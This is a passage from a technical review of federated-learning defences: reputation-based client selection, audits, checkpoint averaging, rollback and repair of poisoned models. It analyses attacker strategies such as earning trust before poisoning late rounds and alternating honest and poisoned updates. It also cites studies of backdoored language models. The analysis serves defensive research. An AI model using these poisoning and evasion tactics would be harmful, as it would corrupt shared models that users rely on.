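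None of the experiments by Allouah, Malinovsky, Otsuka, or Maric and their colleagues gives malicious clients a higher selection rate than honest ones. Malinovsky and colleagues leave unequal sampling to future work. The 2020 experiment varied the attackers' share of the cohort, but its server used a plain average. The AirTrojan study combined forged selection with seven aggregation rules, but its two attackers could never form a majority in a cohort of ten. These studies therefore don't test how well clipping or stored updates would work against attackers who are online four times as often as everyone else.

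## Choosing clients by their record, and attackers who behave well first

Clipping and stored updates limit what malicious clients can do once they are in the cohort. A server that recognises returning clients can also try to keep them out by favouring clients whose past updates looked honest. A detector checks each update as it arrives, and the server adds the result to the client's record, which determines the client's chance of selection in later rounds.

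Choosing clients by their record works well against clients that misbehave from the start, but it also helps an attacker who keeps devices online, trains honestly for most of the run and sends poisoned updates near the end. Because the attacker's devices are always available, they take part more often and build good records faster than honest clients do. The server therefore prefers them just as the attack begins. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) warns that reputation schemes need careful design for this reason.

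### Two counters in MAB-RFL

Wan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Shielding Federated Learning*, treat selection as a multi-armed bandit problem. Their method, MAB-RFL, keeps two counters for each client $k$. $B_k$ counts the updates that the detector judged benign and $M_k$ those it judged malicious, and both start at 1. In each round, the server draws a probability for every client,

$$p_k \sim \text{Beta}(B_k, M_k),$$

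and selects the client with that probability. The Beta distribution covers values between 0 and 1 and has a mean of $B_k/(B_k+M_k)$. A newcomer has a mean of 0.5, and its draws vary widely, so the server keeps trying clients it knows little about.

The server also discards every update that the detector flags, so a malicious client that is likely to be selected does not necessarily harm the model, but it does take a place that an honest client could have filled. In an example with 50 clients, 15 of them malicious, Wan and colleagues found that the model was about 5% less accurate when the server drew ten clients at random and discarded every malicious update than when it selected ten honest clients.

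Now suppose a client sends 50 benign updates and then attacks whenever it is in the cohort, and the detector catches it every time.

| Attacks detected | $B_k$ | $M_k$ | Mean selection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 51 | 11 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 51 | 51 | 0.50 |

The first ten detections take about 11 rounds, and all fifty take about 75. The server treats the client like a newcomer only after the fiftieth detection.

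A client that is online more often builds up this protection faster. One that is always online collects its 50 benign verdicts in about 55 rounds. By then, an honest client that is online a quarter of the time has only about ten benign verdicts, so ten mistaken flags would bring its mean down to 0.5.

How much the record helps depends on the detector. The record adds little if the detector catches every poisoned update, since the server discards them all, and it favours the attacker if the detector catches none, since each poisoned update then improves the attacker's record. In *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, Bouchiha and Blanc (2026) simulated clients' reputations using the rates at which several defences detected a backdoor attack. Malicious clients ended with an average reputation of 0.08 out of 1 under Multi-Krum, which caught 96% of malicious updates on clothing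 pictures, and 0.76 under DeepSight, which caught none.

The record therefore helps an attacker most when the detector catches it in some rounds and misses it in others. Suppose the detector catches half of the poisoned updates, and the client with 50 benign verdicts attacks in the last ten rounds. MAB-RFL would select that client in nine or ten of those rounds, and nearly five poisoned updates would enter the model.

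MAB-RFL performed well in the published tests. With 30% of 50 clients flipping labels on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 68.0% for median aggregation and 77.0% for plain averaging without an attack. But none of the three attacks that Wan and colleagues tested includes a period of good behaviour.

### Recent behaviour in the four-pronged defence

Several of the same researchers addressed this weakness a year later. Wan, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, point out that MAB-RFL keeps selecting attackers who earned its trust early, even when their latest updates are malicious. Their server keeps an overall record ($O$) and a recent one ($R$), which covers the last ten rounds in which the client took part. It uses whichever has the lower share of benign updates:

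$$p_k \sim \begin{cases} \text{Beta}(\alpha + B_k^O,\ \beta + M_k^O) & \text{if } \dfrac{B_k^O}{B_k^O+M_k^O} < \dfrac{B_k^R}{B_k^R+M_k^R},\\[2ex] \text{Beta}(\alpha + B_k^R,\ \beta + M_k^R) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The counts here start at zero, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1. After 50 benign updates, the client in the example has ten benign verdicts in its recent record and a mean of 11/12, or 0.92. Each detected attack then replaces a benign verdict and lowers the mean by 1/12. The mean falls to 0.50 after five detections and 0.08 after ten. Under MAB-RFL, it would still be 0.82 after ten.

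This helps a lot against a long attack but only a little against one limited to the last ten rounds. If the detector again catches half of the poisoned updates, the server selects the client about 7.6 times in those rounds, and 3.8 poisoned updates enter the model instead of 4.7.

The server also has every client take part in the first ten rounds, because it would otherwise have to choose almost at random. This exposes clients that attack immediately, but an attacker willing to wait has a full window of good behaviour by round 11. Requiring every client to take part would also be impractical with phones, most of which are offline at any moment.

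Wan and colleagues measured how much record-based selection adds by removing it from the full defence, which also includes two detectors and a step that cleans up slightly altered updates. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 15 of 50 clients are malicious.

| Attack | Full defence | Without record-based selection | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small coordinated changes | 73.43% | 72.86% | 0.57 |
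| Coordinated reversed updates | 73.96% | 72.52% | 1.44 |
| Label flipping | 74.26% | 72.38% | 1.88 |
| Independent reversed updates | 73.42% | 70.05% | 3.37 |

Each figure is an average of three runs, so the smallest difference may be chance. The detectors contributed more in some cases. For example, removing the outlier detector lowered accuracy under label flipping by 10.5 points. With 48% of clients making small coordinated changes, the full defence still reached 71.6%, while the best of the five rival methods reached 46.4%. However, the experiments do not include a client that behaves well before attacking, although such clients were the reason for the new formula.

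### Alternating good and bad rounds

An attacker can mix poisoned updates with honest ones, instead of switching permanently to poisoned ones, and keep its record at whatever level it needs. The table shows the attacker's long-run mean selection probability if it spaces its poisoned updates evenly and the detector catches all of them.

| Share of updates poisoned | MAB-RFL | Four-pronged defence |
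|---|---|---|
| None | nearly 1 | 0.92 |
| One in ten | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| One in five | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Every second one | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All | nearly 0 | 0.08 |

Using the recent record makes little difference here because it is similar to the overall one. In the last row it even helps the attacker, because the window holds only ten verdicts. The mean therefore never drops below 1/12, and a client that has never sent an honest update still gets into one round in twelve.

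To see when alternating pays, suppose the detector catches a fraction $d$ of poisoned updates and never flags honest ones, and the client poisons a fraction $x$ of its updates. Under MAB-RFL, its selection probability settles at $1-dx$, and the average number of poisoned updates that enter the model per round is

$$x\,(1-d)\,(1-dx).$$

If the detector catches 90% of poisoned updates, a client that attacks every time it is selected gets one poisoned update into the model per 100 rounds, while a client that attacks every second time gets in almost three. If the detector catches half or less, attacking every time works better. Alternating therefore helps the attacker against good detectors, though the client's honest updates may repair some of the damage between attacks.

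Longer punishments make alternating between honest and malicious behavior less attractive. In *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026), the server reduces a client's weight for a fixed number of rounds after each anomaly, then restores it if no new anomaly occurs. This does not deter an attacker who turns malicious just before the model is released, because the remaining rounds of punishment fall after training ends.

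Availability also affects how quickly a client can repair its record. In the four-pronged defence, an always-online client that has been detected ten times in a row needs about 35 rounds to refill its window with benign verdicts. An honest client that is online a quarter of the time needs about 140 rounds to recover from ten mistaken flags.

The attacker may prefer to start again under a new name, because a new identity has a mean of 0.5 in both schemes, compared with 0.08 for a client with ten recent detections. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021) discourages this by giving newcomers a reputation of zero, which also makes honest newcomers wait. In its simulation, a malicious participant that began behaving well at round 100 did not reach the average reputation of good participants until about round 360.

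### Tests with attackers who turn late

A participant's record can be slow to reflect a late attack. In the same simulation, a good participant that turned malicious at round 100 did not fall to the level of the bad ones until about round 260.

Newer schemes react faster, but often not fast enough to stop an attack that starts in the last ten rounds. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026), a fifth of the clients started reversing their updates at round 10. The server took 15 to 20 rounds to identify them, and their scores fell from 1.0 to below 0.3 by round 30. The score is a moving average with a factor of 0.9. If 90% of the old score carries over each round, even a client that scores zero in every round after it starts attacking still has a score of 0.35 ten rounds later, and its average weight over those rounds is about 65% of the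 original. Some attackers' scores rose temporarily when they resumed honest updates.

Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025), in *KeTS*, report the clearest success against late attackers. Their server compares each client's update with that client's previous one. Every client starts with a trust score of 1, which affects its chance of selection and can only fall. If the new update points away from the old one (the cosine of the angle between them is negative), the score drops to zero and the client never takes part again. In a test on handwritten digits with 20% of clients malicious, attackers who started late dropped to a score of zero immediately, because their first poisoned updates pointed away from their earlier honest ones.

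This defence depends on an abrupt change in a client's updates. The late attack in the test used updates crafted to do as much damage as possible. A client that starts relabelling one class late in training might change direction much less, since most of its data would still be correct, but Gangwal and colleagues did not test this. Clients that flip labels from the start send consistent updates, so KeTS reached only 60.5% accuracy against them on clothing images, compared with 69.2% for median aggregation. An extended version that also compares updates with the shared model's recent direction reached 72.2%.

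KeTS may also work less well when clients rarely take part. In the test, the server selected 80 of 100 clients per round, so a client's last update was usually one or two rounds old. A phone's last update might be hundreds of rounds old, and the direction of an honest phone's updates could have changed in that time.

Bouchiha and Blanc varied when a backdoor attack began, with six of 20 clients starting to poison at round 0, 30 or 60 of 100. With their defence, which combines reputation with a filter for outlying updates, the attack success rate stayed near 10% in all three cases, about what guessing among ten classes would produce. But the share of honest updates that the filter rejected rose from 0% when the attack began at round 0 to 7% at round 30 and 13% at round 60. They suggest that late attackers have had more time to blend in.

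The increase in rejected honest updates may have a simpler explanation. Multi-Krum, which was tested for comparison, keeps 13 of the 20 updates in every round. Before the attack starts, all the clients behave well, so each loses about 35% of its updates. Once the six attackers are active, they take six of the seven rejections, which leaves one for the 14 honest clients. At these rates, 7%, 16% and 24% of honest updates would be rejected for the three starting times, close to the reported 7%, 18% and 26%. The increase is therefore weak evidence about how well late attackers hide.

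The experiment also does not show whether good behaviour gets a client selected more often. Reputation in this scheme determines which clients may join the next training task, but the same 20 clients take part throughout each task. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) keeps selection independent of trust so that any differences in its results come from how the server weights and filters updates.

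Some schemes give a client's record too little weight to keep out an attacker with good equipment. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) scores participants from 0 to 1, with up to 0.4 for hardware, 0.3 for reputation, 0.2 for being idle and 0.1 for a fast connection. A powerful, idle and well-connected machine with zero reputation therefore scores 0.7, while an honest client with a perfect reputation and middling values for everything else scores 0.65.

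### Audits with penalties

A server could check how clients produced their updates instead of judging the updates by their appearance. Seddik and colleagues add audits and penalties to their setting with one trainer per step. The model's owner audits a random 10% of steps, and an audit detects a malicious step 90% of the time, so a malicious step has a 9% chance of being detected. Each time the owner catches a trainer, it cuts that trainer's weight by 20%, which makes the trainer less likely to be selected.

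In an experiment where half of the 100 trainers were malicious, the backdoor worked on 99.52% of triggered inputs without audits and on 7.20% with them. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 80%, and the audits added less than 3% to the computing time.

The drop is surprisingly large if each penalty affects only the trainer caught, as the method specifies. Over 10,000 steps, the owner would catch each of the 50 malicious trainers five or six times on average, which would cut their weights by about 70% but still leave the group with more than a fifth of the steps. The backdoor took only two malicious steps to plant and survived 27 honest ones, so by the paper's formulas it should still have been active nearly all the time. If each detection instead cut the whole group's weight, the group's share of the steps would fall below 1%, which would fit the reported result much better.

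Weights can only fall under this scheme, so an attacker cannot build trust above the starting level by behaving well. But it can keep its full weight by training honestly until it is ready to attack. If it then needs two malicious steps, it has an 83% chance of getting both past the audits. The defence relies on attackers not knowing when training will end.

It also works only if the owner can repeat a training step, which requires the data used in that step. In federated learning those data stay with the client, and Seddik and colleagues themselves note that such a system cannot audit what an update was based on.

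*TrustFed* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) adds audits to federated learning by making an exception to clients' data privacy. The server first runs lightweight checks on some clients' models and updates the probability that each client is malicious. When a probability passes a threshold, training stops and the suspects must hand over their original data and a record of their calculations. Hospitals might accept this under a suitable contract, but phone keyboard users are unlikely to.

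The checks that need little computation also assume that a malicious client is malicious from the first round, so early good behaviour counts in its favour. Suppose a check flags 80% of malicious models and 10% of honest ones. Each clean result divides the odds that a client is malicious by 4.5, and each flag multiplies them by 8. After five clean results, it takes four flags to bring the odds back to at least their starting level.

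### Records under secure aggregation

Most of these schemes require the server to see each client's update, which secure aggregation prevents. In the defence by Assumpcao and Villas, the server instead judges each round as a whole, using the average loss that clients report. Every client starts with a reputation of 1. The server multiplies the reputation of each client that trained in a round by 0.85 if the round was bad and by 1.2 if it was good, up to a maximum of 1. Clients with higher reputations are more likely to become candidates for the next round.

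Honest clients in a bad round also lose reputation, but one good round restores it, because 0.85 × 1.2 is slightly more than 1. The attacker recovers the same way, so if it behaves well every second time it takes part, its reputation never falls below 0.85. A backdoor or a single flipped class might not raise the average loss enough to trigger a penalty.

Judging whole rounds also works best when malicious clients are few and cohorts are small. The experiments had one attacker among 12 clients and six places per round, so honest clients trained in many rounds without the attacker. With cohorts of 100 and an effective malicious share of 3.9%, about 98% of rounds would include at least one malicious client, so honest and malicious clients would have similar records.

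*Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) gets more information by dividing the clients of one round into overlapping groups. The server sees only the sum for each group, tests the resulting models on its own data and works out which clients the weak groups have in common. The experiments used 15 clients, some of which shifted every label by one class. The table shows F1 scores for identifying five attackers on CIFAR-10.

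| Method | Similar data | Uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing groups within and between rounds | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Decoding overlapping groups in each round | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Inspecting individual updates by direction | 1.00 | 0.57 |

Group comparison did better on uneven data than a simple method with access to every update, so secure aggregation does not rule out useful records. But every client took part in every round of the test, as hospitals might. When Xhemrishi and colleagues tried to adapt the decoding method to cohorts that change each round, they got no meaningful results.

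They also warn that privacy may weaken late in training. As the shared model converges, a client's models from consecutive rounds become almost identical, so a server could combine group sums from several rounds to isolate one client's model. The privacy risk would therefore be greatest in the rounds when the server most needs to catch a late attacker.

### Honest clients with unusual data

Detectors generally look for updates that differ from the rest, and an honest client with rare data may send such updates in every round. A defence that considers each round separately rejects these updates one at a time. If the server chooses clients by their record, it also invites this client less often after those rejections, which gives the client fewer chances to improve its record.

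In Bouchiha and Blanc's experiments with uneven data, Multi-Krum wrongly rejected about a quarter of honest clients' updates, and FLAME about 40%. Under MAB-RFL's formula, an honest client whose updates the detector flags a quarter of the time would settle at a selection probability of 0.75. Clients with the most unusual data would probably be flagged more often and settle at a lower probability.

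Attackers can avoid the problem while building trust because they decide what to send. ACE, the attack on contribution scores, showed that a client can imitate the group's next update without training on its own data. Suppose an attacker's availability already gives it an effective share of 31%. If its clients keep a selection probability of 0.98 while honest clients average 0.75, its share rises to 37% before it sends any harmful updates.

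Permanent exclusion is the harshest version of this. Gangwal and colleagues note that an excluded client may hold most of the examples of one class, and the model then loses those examples.

To soften the effect, *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) sorts clients into three groups. Trusted clients count fully in the average, suspicious ones count in part, and only untrusted ones are excluded. Their scores combine performance, statistical anomalies and behaviour over time, and the threshold for trust becomes stricter as the model converges. The checks are therefore strictest when a late attacker would strike. But honest clients with unusual data are also more likely to fail them in those rounds, when an attacker with a spotless record would benefit most from their absence.

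## Protecting the closing rounds and the released model

An attacker who waits until the last rounds to poison the model needs to know when training will end, and needs the server to release the model from the final round. The server controls both, so it can hide the stopping round, select clients more carefully in the closing rounds, or release something other than the final model. Several of these options use checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from particular rounds.

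| Option | What the server needs | Evidence against late attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the stopping round | a private schedule | calculations only |
| Sample more strictly at the end | extra time, or many more connected clients | calculations only |
| Finish with honest-only rounds | vetted clients with representative data | good for label flipping, mixed for backdoors |
| Average late checkpoints | copies of recent models | none from federated learning |
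| Accept or reject models by tests | labelled data, or clients that test honestly | simulations with a single attacker |

### Hiding the stopping round

Suppose training is equally likely to stop after any of 100 rounds. An attacker poisons five rounds in a row, and the effect lasts for ten more. The poison reaches users only if training stops after one of those 15 rounds, so the attack succeeds about 15% of the time. An attacker who knew when training would stop could succeed every time.

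The attacker can improve its odds by poisoning more often. Repeating the five-round attack every 15 rounds would cover all 100 rounds, but it would take 35 poisoned rounds. That increases the risk of detection and is harder under a minimum gap between turns. Hiding when training ends does not help against a backdoor that outlasts the whole window, such as the one in *SPA* that survived more than 900 honest rounds.

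Seddik and colleagues call the attacker's ignorance of the stopping point the "blind horizon". They consider it natural in their system because the model's owner keeps the schedule private, but they did not test how much an attacker could infer about the schedule. Their tests without audits suggest that hiding the stopping point gives little protection against an attacker who controls half of the trainers and never stops poisoning.

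*Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (2020) notes that training may continue until the model reaches a target, such as a certain accuracy, on the server's validation data. Every selected client receives the current model and can test it on its own examples to see when progress levels off. Attackers who are always available see the most versions of the model. If they can narrow the stopping point to a range of 20 rounds, the same attack succeeds 75% of the time.

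A server could avoid this by training for a secret, random number of rounds after the model reaches its target. Alternatively, it could stop at a fixed round and release a model drawn at random from the last 100 checkpoints. The draw happens after training, so clients have nothing to observe. An attack on the last five rounds would then succeed only 5% of the time, and an earlier attack at most 15%. The released model would be about 50 rounds old on average, which should matter little once training has converged.

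Allouah and colleagues analyse an algorithm that also returns a model from a random round, and their guarantee applies to that model instead of the last one. However, they choose from all rounds, including the earliest, and do not present this random choice as a defence. No published experiment appears to have tested either form of random release against a late attacker.

### Stricter sampling and vetted clients

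Some precautions are too slow for a whole training run but practical for 20 rounds. One is to invite clients from the whole register and wait for everyone invited to connect. At a day per round, this would take 20 days. It would reduce the share of places held by an attacker with 10% of the clients from 31% to 10%. In the single-parameter model, if a long attack has already moved the parameter 31% of the way to the attacker's preferred value, the 20 stricter rounds reduce this to 10% when clients close a fifth of the gap per round, but only to 24% when they close 2%.

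Another precaution is a larger cohort. With an effective malicious share of 31%, the condition from Allouah and colleagues requires cohorts of about 519 clients throughout a 200-round run, or about 400 if it is applied only to the last 20 rounds. A server that used 32 clients in each of the first 180 rounds and 400 in each of the last 20 would make about 13,800 client selections instead of 104,000. But it would rely on the closing rounds to repair any earlier damage, and it would still need a robust aggregation rule.

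The strictest version admits only vetted clients at the end, such as hospitals under contract or phones that the operator owns. If the vetting works, no attackers take part in these rounds. The vetted clients' data must also resemble everyone else's, because the final rounds would otherwise skew the model towards an unusual group. For label flipping, the 2020 experiment suggests that even a few rounds without attackers can be enough to protect the model.

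The theory for backdoors is less encouraging than it first appears. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, study a server that scales down the model's parameters whenever their overall length exceeds $\rho$, then adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each parameter. Malicious clients poison one round and train honestly afterwards. The proof limits how far the poisoned model can differ from an unpoisoned one, and $k$ clean rounds multiply that limit by

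$$\left(2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho}{\sigma}\right)-1\right)^k,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the attack comes in the last round, $k$ is zero and the limit does not shrink. If $\rho$ is twice $\sigma$, ten clean rounds reduce it by 37% and 50 rounds by 90%. If $\rho$ is three times $\sigma$, 50 rounds reduce it by only 13%.

At these ratios, the noise is much larger than the model. A simple classifier for handwritten digits has 7,850 parameters, so the noise across all of them typically has a length of about 89 times $\sigma$. If $\rho$ is twice $\sigma$, that is about 44 times the maximum length the server allows for the model. A usable model needs a much higher ratio of $\rho$ to $\sigma$, but then each clean round barely changes the limit. The experiments used only simple classifiers of this kind, and longer training did not increase the largest trigger that the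 method could guarantee against. Xie and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems.

Experiments with language models also suggest that a few honest rounds may not remove a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave a model with 6.9 billion parameters a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, at a pace that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The training was centralised, and a federated round contains many such steps, so the numbers do not translate directly into rounds. But because the pace varied, a server could not safely fix the number of honest rounds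 in advance.

### Averaging late checkpoints

The server can also average the parameters of several late checkpoints and release the result. This requires only copies of the shared model, which the server has even under secure aggregation.

If clients in the single-parameter model close a fifth of the gap per round, an attacker who fills 31% of the places for the last ten rounds moves the final parameter 28% of the way to the attacker's preferred value. Averaging the last ten checkpoints reduces this only to 20%, because all ten contain some poison. Averaging the last 20 reduces it to 10%, and averaging the last 50 reduces it to 4%. Averaging therefore works best when the window is much longer than the attack.

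An attacker who expects the server to average $K$ checkpoints can compensate by making their last update $K$ times larger. If the server averages 20 checkpoints, an attacker trying to replace the model in a cohort of 100 would have to multiply their update by 2,000 instead of 100. Norm bounding would easily limit such an update.

Real networks may not behave like a single parameter, since averaging two models' parameters does not average their outputs. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) cites research showing that models can be merged by averaging if they lie in the same loss basin, a connected region of good parameter values. Late checkpoints from one training run probably lie in the same basin, so averaging them need not reduce accuracy much.

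The closest evidence on security comes from *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024), which merges language models compromised by different backdoor attacks. All three merging methods it tested lowered the attack success rate. Its models came from separate attacks, but the late checkpoints of one federated run may all contain the same backdoor. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) averages models from successive rounds of a clean-up procedure and reports that this helps to erase backdoors, but the clean-up itself accounts for part of that effect. Averaging late checkpoints from a poisoned federated run appears to be untested.

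### FPP's rollback rule

Instead of diluting a bad round, a server can cancel it. FPP, the loss-based defence by Assumpcao and Villas, works this way. Let $e_t$ be the average reported loss of the current model and $e^*$ that of the last approved one. The server cancels the latest round if

$$e_t > \gamma\,e^*,$$

with $\gamma = 1.25$ in the experiments. It then restores the last approved checkpoint and chooses a new cohort. If the model passes, it becomes the new approved checkpoint and its loss becomes the new $e^*$. In their tests with a single attacker, FPP reached an accuracy of about 80%, similar to a trimmed mean. Assumpcao and Villas leave backdoors to future work.

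Over-represented attackers can distort the average loss because they report losses too. Suppose they make up 31% of the candidates and report a loss of zero after a poisoned round. Honest clients' losses must then rise by 81% before the server cancels the round, compared with 39% if attackers make up 10%. Attackers can also exaggerate their losses to get good rounds cancelled.

The server could use the median of the reported losses, since it sees each one. But with an effective share of 31%, attackers would still be a majority about 11% of the time among the nine candidates used in the experiments. Nobody appears to have tested this change.

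A targeted attack can pass the server's check even if every client reports honestly. Suppose a model has ten equally common classes, each with an average loss of 0.5, and label flipping triples the loss for dogs to 1.5. The overall average rises from 0.5 to 0.6, a 20% increase that is small enough for the server to approve the round. But the probability the model typically gives the correct label on a dog picture has fallen from 61% to 22%.

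The rule also misses gradual damage, because the server updates $e^*$ after every approved round. If the loss rises by 20% in each of five rounds, it ends up 2.5 times as high without the server cancelling any round.

FPP checks each model when it selects clients for the next round, so it never checks the final model. The server can fix this by asking one more set of candidates to test it before release.

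### Testing each class

Testing each class separately would expose the attack on dogs, because the loss on dogs triples while the average loss hardly changes. If the server has labelled examples of every class, it can compare each class's recall across late checkpoints and release one in which no class's recall has suddenly dropped. The test set needs enough examples of each class, because if the true recall on dogs is 73%, chance alone can move the measured recall by about nine points either way with 100 dog pictures and by less than three with 1,000.

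A server without such data can ask clients to test the model. In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), ten randomly chosen clients compare, class by class, each new model's errors with those of about 20 earlier models. Each client votes to reject the new model if the errors have changed unusually, and the server discards the model if enough clients object. The server doesn't need to see individual updates, so the method works with secure aggregation.

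Andreina and colleagues tested it on a CIFAR-10 model that had already trained for 10,000 rounds, so the test is relevant to late attacks. One malicious client tried to replace the model with one that classified cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. When rejection required five votes, the clients caught every poisoned update and wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of honest rounds. The method also worked when the researchers switched it on partway through training, so a server could reserve it for the closing rounds. In the lower-overhead version, clients vote on each model during the next round, so a new set of clients would have to vote on the final model.

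Andreina and colleagues estimate that a group of ten voters can tolerate about three malicious ones. If attackers fill 10% of the places on average, they hold more than three in about 1.3% of votes. At an effective share of 31%, they do so in 37% of votes. High availability therefore weakens this check too, unless the server draws voters from a vetted group.

### Backdoors with unknown triggers

The striped-background attack was detectable because it disturbed the model's answers on other pictures. A more careful backdoor may have no such side effects, in which case testing every class on ordinary data would not detect it. To measure the attack success rate, the server would need inputs with the trigger, which only the attacker knows. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026), backdoored language models gave toxic answers to 99.7% to 100% of triggered prompts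 but only 0.3% to 0.5% of ordinary ones.

The same study looks for traces in the changes between checkpoints instead of in the model's answers. Its detector scored 0.72, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1, but it needed 24 example training runs with the same type of backdoor for each model. With eight examples, it scored only 0.35. A server can hardly prepare such examples for a backdoor it has not anticipated.

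### Repairing a poisoned model

If the server identifies malicious clients only near the end, removing them does not undo what they have already contributed. A server that knows when the attack began can return to an earlier checkpoint. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, point out that it often won't know. Their method repeats the training without the detected clients but asks the remaining ones to do little of the work again. The server stores every model $w_t$ and every client's update $g_t^i$, then estimates what client $i$ would have sent for the recovered model $\hat w_t$:

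$$\hat g_t^i = g_t^i + H_t^i\,(\hat w_t-w_t).$$

$H_t^i$ describes how the client's update changes when the model changes, and the server approximates it from past rounds. To stop errors from accumulating, clients compute real updates in the first and last rounds, at regular intervals in between, and whenever an estimate looks abnormally large. In one test on handwritten digits, FedRecover lowered the success rate of a backdoor planted by 40 malicious clients from 100% to 1%, and it saved clients 88% of the work of full retraining on average.

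The method requires individual updates, so it can't be used with ordinary secure aggregation. Storing the updates would take about 109 terabytes for a keyboard model with 1.4 million parameters, trained for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones per round.

*FedTrident* (2026), a defence for systems that classify road conditions, repairs the final model with less computation by subtracting a detected attacker's past contributions. Plain subtraction suits late attacks best, because after an early attack honest clients may already have repaired most of the damage, and subtracting the full contribution would overcorrect the model.

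Other methods clean the model without reconstructing its history, but Cao and colleagues note that some backdoor-removal tools need clean training data, which a federated server usually lacks. Syros and colleagues' defence, DROP, avoids that need by training the shared model on synthetic examples, using the combined outputs of client models that appear benign. This training and DROP's filters for suspicious clients together kept the average attack success rate at 1.93% across ten training configurations. DROP protected less reliably when clients' data differed, and it again requires the server to see individual client models.

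A repair that relies on clients can also give the attacker another chance. FedRecover ends with rounds of real updates from the remaining clients, so any malicious client that the detector missed can poison the recovered model just before release.
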